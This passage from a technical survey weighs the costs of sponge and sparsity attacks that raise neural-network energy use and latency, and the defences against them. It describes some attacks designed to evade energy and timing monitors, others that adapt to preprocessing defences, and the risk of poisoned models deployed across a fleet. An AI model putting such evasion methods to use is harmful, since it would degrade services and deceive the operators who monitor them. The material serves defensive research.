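| 90% | 1 hour 28 minutes | 3 hours 21 minutes |

A phone that runs a network now and then is closer to the first row, and a sensor that does little besides run one is closer to the last. Wang and colleagues kept their phones' other power use low, so their results also resemble the last row and overstate the loss in everyday use.

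The formula doesn't hold for a device that starts each inference as soon as the last one ends. If the attack slows inference, the device performs fewer inferences per hour. Its power draw may hardly change, so the battery may last about as long but support fewer inferences per charge.

### When a higher cost becomes a failure

An operator may absorb an 11% increase without noticing, while a much smaller one can stop a system that has no room to spare. Gu and colleagues analyse this step with a formula of the same shape, applied to time. If a stage normally takes a share f of a system's response time and an attack slows it by a factor A, the whole response takes 1 + f·(A − 1) times as long. With a usual response time T and a deadline D, the system is late only if

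A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Suppose a recognition system takes 20 milliseconds, half of them in the neural network, and has to answer within 30. To make it miss that deadline, an attack must more than double the network's running time. The largest slowdown Krithivasan and colleagues measured on a zero-skipping accelerator was a factor of 1.59, so no attack they tested would make this system late. If the deadline were 22 milliseconds, a slowdown of just over 1.2 times would be enough.

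Much larger slowdowns also shrink when measured across a whole pipeline. Gu and colleagues cite SlowTrack, an attack that floods a vehicle's object tracker with false objects. It slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 454 on average and the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28.

Queues can have the opposite effect and magnify a small slowdown. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random at one server, take a random time to process and wait their turn. The average time from arrival to answer is the processing time divided by the share of time the server is free. If an attack raises the average processing time by 5%, the effect depends on how busy the server already was:

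| Server busy before attack | Server busy after attack | Increase in average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 11% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 91% |

If a server is running at 90% of its capacity, a 12% slowdown would overload it, and the queue, made up mostly of other users' requests, would grow for as long as the attack lasted. In one experiment that Gu and colleagues cite, an attack raised the demand on a shared cloud server by a factor of 2.16, and the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary requests rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8.

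A sparsity attack usually causes no lasting change in the network, so one adversarial image doesn't make the next image use more energy. But queues and heat do carry over to later inputs. A device that overheats lowers its clock speed, so it also processes ordinary inputs slowly until it cools.

Power caps can cause a sudden drop in speed. When Luo and colleagues ran a language model on one reasoning request at a time, each GPU drew about 420 watts. A cap of 400 watts had no effect on speed, but a cap of 300 watts cut it by a factor of 3.1 and raised the server's energy per token by a factor of 2.5. An attack that raised power demand slightly above a cap might therefore do no harm, but a much larger increase could slow the service severely.

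Data centres are also vulnerable because operators often install more equipment than the power supply could run at full load, expecting that the machines will rarely all peak together. Shumailov and colleagues warn that an attacker who caused spikes on many machines at once could overload the supply. A sparsity attack would have to reach many zero-skipping chips at the same moment, which seems more plausible with a poisoned model deployed across a fleet than with scattered queries.

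The effect of a missed deadline depends on the rest of the system. If there is a timeout, a delayed inference may return no answer. A late detection could cause a vehicle to crash, or to stop safely if its designers planned for the delay.

### Live services

No published attack on activation sparsity appears to have targeted a live service, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of one across a fleet. The tests on Microsoft's translator and on a commercial mixture-of-experts service measured response times, not energy, and neither aimed to remove zeros. According to Gu and colleagues, most studies of latency attacks report only the increase in the model's own resource use. Few give the deadline, the spare time or the stage's share of the total, so readers can't work out whether an attack would make a system fail.

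The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because an operator could easily miss one. On Luo and colleagues' server, energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2 as the load rose from one request per second to 16. An operator would not notice an increase of 0.6% amid variation that large. An attack could also go unnoticed in published averages. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours is the average for whichever model serves the median prompt, so an attack on a different model would usually leave it unchanged.

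## Defences and what they cost

A defence usually runs on every input, hostile or not, so its own energy use counts against it. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues conclude that a defence has to cost less than the attack it prevents. Suppose an attack affects a share s of inputs and adds energy Δ to each, and a defence prevents a share r of that increase. The defence saves energy overall only if it adds less than

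s · r · Δ

to each inference. In the simulation by Shumailov and colleagues, sponge images added about 1.6 millijoules to the 51.7 that ResNet-18 used on an ordinary photograph. If 5% of inputs are hostile, even a perfect defence can afford only 0.08 millijoules per image, or 0.16% of the inference. An operator with a deadline to meet may accept a higher cost.

Krithivasan and colleagues therefore left out defences that rebuild each image with a generative network, and tested three with lower overhead: input smoothing, activation thresholding and adversarial training.

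### Smoothing the input

Smoothing tries to erase the attacker's changes before the image reaches the network. One method rounds each colour value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, to k bits:

x_q = round(2^k · x) / 2^k

Another defence is to save the image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. On one CIFAR-10 network, 4-bit rounding or JPEG compression at quality 85 out of 100 undid 5% to 6% of the attack's effect on sparsity and reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 5%. If an attack had cut the share of zeros from 60% to 35%, either defence would raise it to about 36.5%.

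These tests used the version of the attack with no limit on the alteration. Smoothing might work better against the bounded version, whose changes can be smaller than one brightness level. But Krithivasan and colleagues assumed that the attacker would not adapt to any of their defences, so even these small gains may be overstated.

Later work on a different target suggests that a defence's success depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts to it. DefQ, a defence from 2023, uses a JPEG setting tuned to the traces that the attack on early exits leaves in an image. It restored early exits for at least 85% of images, and its developers expected such methods to survive adaptive attacks. The 2026 cloud test, partly the work of Gu and colleagues, used an attack that more than doubled the demand on a shared server by lowering a device's confidence in its answers. However, twelve kinds of preprocessing,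 including JPEG compression and rounding, failed once the attacker took them into account, and the device still sent at least 99.8% of its images to the server.

Smoothing does not defend against near-uniform images, which have no fine detail to remove. It also flattens other images, which in many networks leaves fewer zero activations, so it could raise energy use on ordinary inputs.

### Clearing small activations

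Activation thresholding sets every activation below a chosen value to zero. Krithivasan and colleagues started with each layer's average activation on attacked images, then adjusted the threshold while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit. The defence had a negligible effect when no loss was allowed, and undid 6% to 8% of the attack's effect on sparsity when a 5% loss was allowed. The thresholds came from images made by the same attack, which gave the defender an advantage.

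The result is a little surprising, since many of the activations the attack adds are small. Ordinary images probably produce many small activations too, and the network seems to depend on them. An attacker who knew the thresholds could also change the search to count only activations above their layer's threshold.

Adversarial training retrains the network with attacked images added to the training data. Krithivasan and colleagues report similar findings for this defence. If the retraining rewarded only correct labels, it had little to correct, because the attack is designed to leave the labels unchanged.

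Adversarial training has worked better against early-exit attacks. Gu and colleagues cite a test on language models in which it brought the average exit under attack from layer 11.49 back to between 6.1 and 6.4, which is no later than the average exit without an attack. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 8 to 18 percentage points.

### Monitoring density, time and energy

An operator can also leave the computation alone and watch for unusual inputs. No single measurement covers every attack:

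| Monitor | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activation density | Fewer zeros | Extra tokens, or data that flips more bits |
| Running time | Extra clock cycles | Extra energy on chips that only gate their multipliers |
| Energy | Any large enough increase in energy | Increases smaller than the sensor's noise |

Some attacks are designed to evade monitoring. Raptis and Stratigopoulos count an attack on a spiking network as successful only if the network's answer and the number of steps it takes to settle on that answer both stay close to normal, so that monitoring accuracy and delay would not reveal the attack.

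Density looks the easiest to monitor, because a zero-skipping chip already detects zeros and could count them. Gu and colleagues list this defence and cite Müller and Quiring, who did not test it.

The main difficulty is choosing the energy ratio that should trigger an alarm. When Brachemi Meftah and colleagues ran ordinary CIFAR-10 images through ResNet-18, the ratio ranged from 84.96% to 88.30%. Images with small adversarial alterations ranged from 85.11% to 88.55%, so a threshold just above the ordinary range would miss most of them. It would catch near-uniform images, which had ratios of 88.45% to 88.48%. On MobileNetV2, however, near-uniform images used less energy than the average ordinary image.

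Shumailov and colleagues propose a cut-off. Before deployment, the operator measures the energy or time of ordinary inputs and sets a maximum. The system then stops any inference that exceeds it and returns an error. Their ResNet-18 figures give an idea of the cost. Ordinary photographs used 51.7 millijoules with a spread of 0.5. If that spread is a standard deviation and the values follow a normal distribution, the possible cut-offs are:

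| Cut-off | Ordinary photographs rejected | Largest increase that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 52.3 mJ (average plus one standard deviation) | 16% | 1.0% |
| 52.8 mJ (plus two) | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 53.3 mJ (plus three) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Without a cut-off, the strongest sponge images raised energy use by 3.1%. The loosest cut-off would reject them, but an attacker could weaken the attack slightly to stay under the limit. A cut-off strict enough to prevent most of the increase rejects about one in six ordinary photographs. Each rejected photograph still uses energy up to the cut-off without producing an answer, and a user who tries again uses that energy a second time.

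A density limit would reject more images from some honest users than from others. On ResNet-18, the densest photographs Müller and Quiring selected produced fewer zero activations on average than images from either search, so a limit strict enough to stop the searched images would also reject many of these photographs. Flat scenes like these are a tiny share of a varied collection, but they could make up most of what an underwater camera records.

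Averages over many inputs are more sensitive. With the same spread, the average energy of 100 photographs would vary by only about 0.05 millijoules, so an attack that added 2% to every image would stand out clearly. If the attack affected only 5% of images, the operator would need about 900 images to detect it with reasonable confidence. But a change of scenery would also move the average. As Krithivasan and colleagues note, an alert doesn't undo the attack. The operator still has to block the sender or, if someone has tampered with the model, replace or repair it, for example by the pruning that Hasan and colleagues tested.

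### Training for more zeros

Training can also make a network sparser. Müller and Quiring trained ResNet-18 further on flat photographs, which raised sparsity on other flat photographs by 4.5% on average. Further training on randomly chosen photographs did not raise it. They did not test whether attacks became less effective.

Sparser networks use less energy, but the gap between ordinary and worst-case use grows. On the chip from the earlier worked example, where 60% of the dense energy scales with density, training that cut the ordinary density from 0.45 to 0.20 would have these effects:

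| Input | Energy before sparsity training | Energy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Attack that adds 0.25 to the density | 0.82 (+22%) | 0.67 (+29%) |
| No zeros at all | 1.00 (+49%) | 1.00 (+92%) |

The percentages rise even though the sparser network never uses more energy than the original. An operator who pays for electricity gains whether or not the network is attacked, but an operator who fits a smaller battery because ordinary use has fallen to 0.52 has less protection against an attack.

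### Limiting the work admitted

A work cap limits the number of items a system processes. It doesn't depend on detecting hostile inputs, so an attacker can't defeat it by evading detection. Gu and colleagues stress that the cap's position matters. A cap on the items entering a stage limits that stage's work, while a cap on the results leaving it usually limits only the work of later stages.

A cap on a model's output doesn't necessarily limit its computation. An object detector proposes many boxes around possible objects, then compares them and removes duplicates. In one test, lowering the maximum number of final boxes from 300 to 10 cut the output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. The software applied this limit after comparing the boxes, so the test doesn't show that the comparisons took any less time. When a language model writes text, a cap on output tokens also limits the number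 of steps, because each token takes one step to produce.

The clearest test of a cap on incoming work comes from object tracking. TrackShield (2026), co-written by the same survey's first author, limits how many objects a tracker tries to match between video frames. Under attack, these limits alone cut tracking time from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds, and further measures cut it to 6.3. The defence added about one millisecond per frame. It did not cover an earlier step, used in some trackers, that identifies objects by appearance, and that step still took almost 11 seconds under attack. The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence.

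Caps can also discard genuine detections. In another tracking system from 2026, a cap that almost eliminated the slowdown let through only 42% of them with one detector.

### Why a cap on activations changes the answer

Caps suit tokens and experts fairly well. If a service stops a language model after 1,000 output tokens, the user loses the rest of the answer, but the first 1,000 tokens are unchanged. A mixture-of-experts router already selects a fixed number of experts per token, and the model learned to work with that number. Rebalancing experts between GPUs spreads the work but doesn't limit it.

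ReLU has no such limit. It keeps every positive value, and the next layer needs all of them to calculate the intended sum. Suppose that four activations of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 have weights of 1, −2, 2 and 5. Their weighted sum is

3 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 3

If the chip is allowed to process only two activations and keeps the two largest, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1. The two values it drops are small but have large weights, so later layers use the wrong sum and the final answer may change.

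Fixed top-k selection keeps only the k largest activations in a layer, which can build a cap on activity into the network. If engineers apply the rule during training as well as inference, the weights can adapt to the loss of the other activations. The cap still can't limit the first layer's work on the raw image.

Limiting the network to k values reduces its accuracy somewhat, because some inputs need more. No published study of sparsity attacks appears to have measured this loss, and evidence from related methods is mixed. Szatkowski and colleagues found that language models could drop many small activations and keep 99% of their performance, while the image networks in the thresholding tests lost accuracy while gaining very little sparsity. Neither test used a network trained with a fixed k.

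A higher k would affect fewer ordinary inputs but let an attacker raise energy use further. TrackShield sets its caps at the level that 99% of ordinary frames stay below. If a network used the same rule in each of 20 layers, up to a fifth of ordinary inputs could exceed at least one cap.

### Provisioning for the worst case

Shumailov and colleagues argue that a cut-off may be enough to protect a battery, but that a system with a deadline needs hardware that can handle the worst case, and possibly a fallback. Their example of a fallback is a confused self-driving car that slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver.

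The simplest worst case to plan for is an input with no zeros. For DenseNet-121 on the simulated chip, this means allowing for 32% more energy than an ordinary photograph uses. For some networks, the operator can justify a smaller margin. Shumailov and colleagues calculated interval bounds showing that no image can raise DenseNet-121's density, counted over all its values, above 0.829. Their measurements at lower densities lie close to a straight line, and extending it to 0.829 gives an increase of only about 4%. For ResNet-50 the bound is 0.998, so it barely reduces the margin. The largest increase found by an attack is not a safe margin, because a better attack may exceed it.

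Krithivasan and colleagues write that designing for the worst case essentially loses the benefits of sparsity. This is true when the designer chooses a battery size or promises a number of camera frames, but sparsity still reduces the electricity used on ordinary inputs.

A service also needs to limit its total energy use. For networks that take fixed-size images, limiting the number of queries does this, because each query can use only a limited amount of energy. On the chip that Shumailov and colleagues simulated, 1,000 ResNet-18 queries could use at most about 59 joules, compared with 52 for ordinary photographs.

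Per-customer limits fail if an attacker opens many accounts. In the 2026 cloud test, a shared limit on all unidentified customers cut the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. It also raised the rejection rate for unidentified customers' honest requests from 2.8% to 52.1%.

### Inference at constant cost

An operator can remove the attacker's lever altogether by processing every zero, but ordinary inputs then lose their savings. The energy ratios from Shumailov and colleagues give the price of doing so on their simulated chip:

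| Network | Increase from always running dense | Increase from the strongest sponge images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 3.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22% | 2.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 41% | 2.2% |

Running dense as a defence against sponge inputs raises energy use on every input, not only the hostile ones. Even if every input were hostile, zero-skipping would use less energy than running dense, except where the overhead of skipping exceeds the energy it still saves, as with SCNN near full density.

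The main reason to make every inference use the same time and energy is therefore predictability. Constant running time also stops an observer from learning about an input by timing the inference. An operator who needs only predictable timing can keep some of the energy savings by using gating, which saves energy on zeros without changing the running time. An attacker who removes zeros could make a chip with gating miss a deadline only if the extra power forced it to slow its clock.
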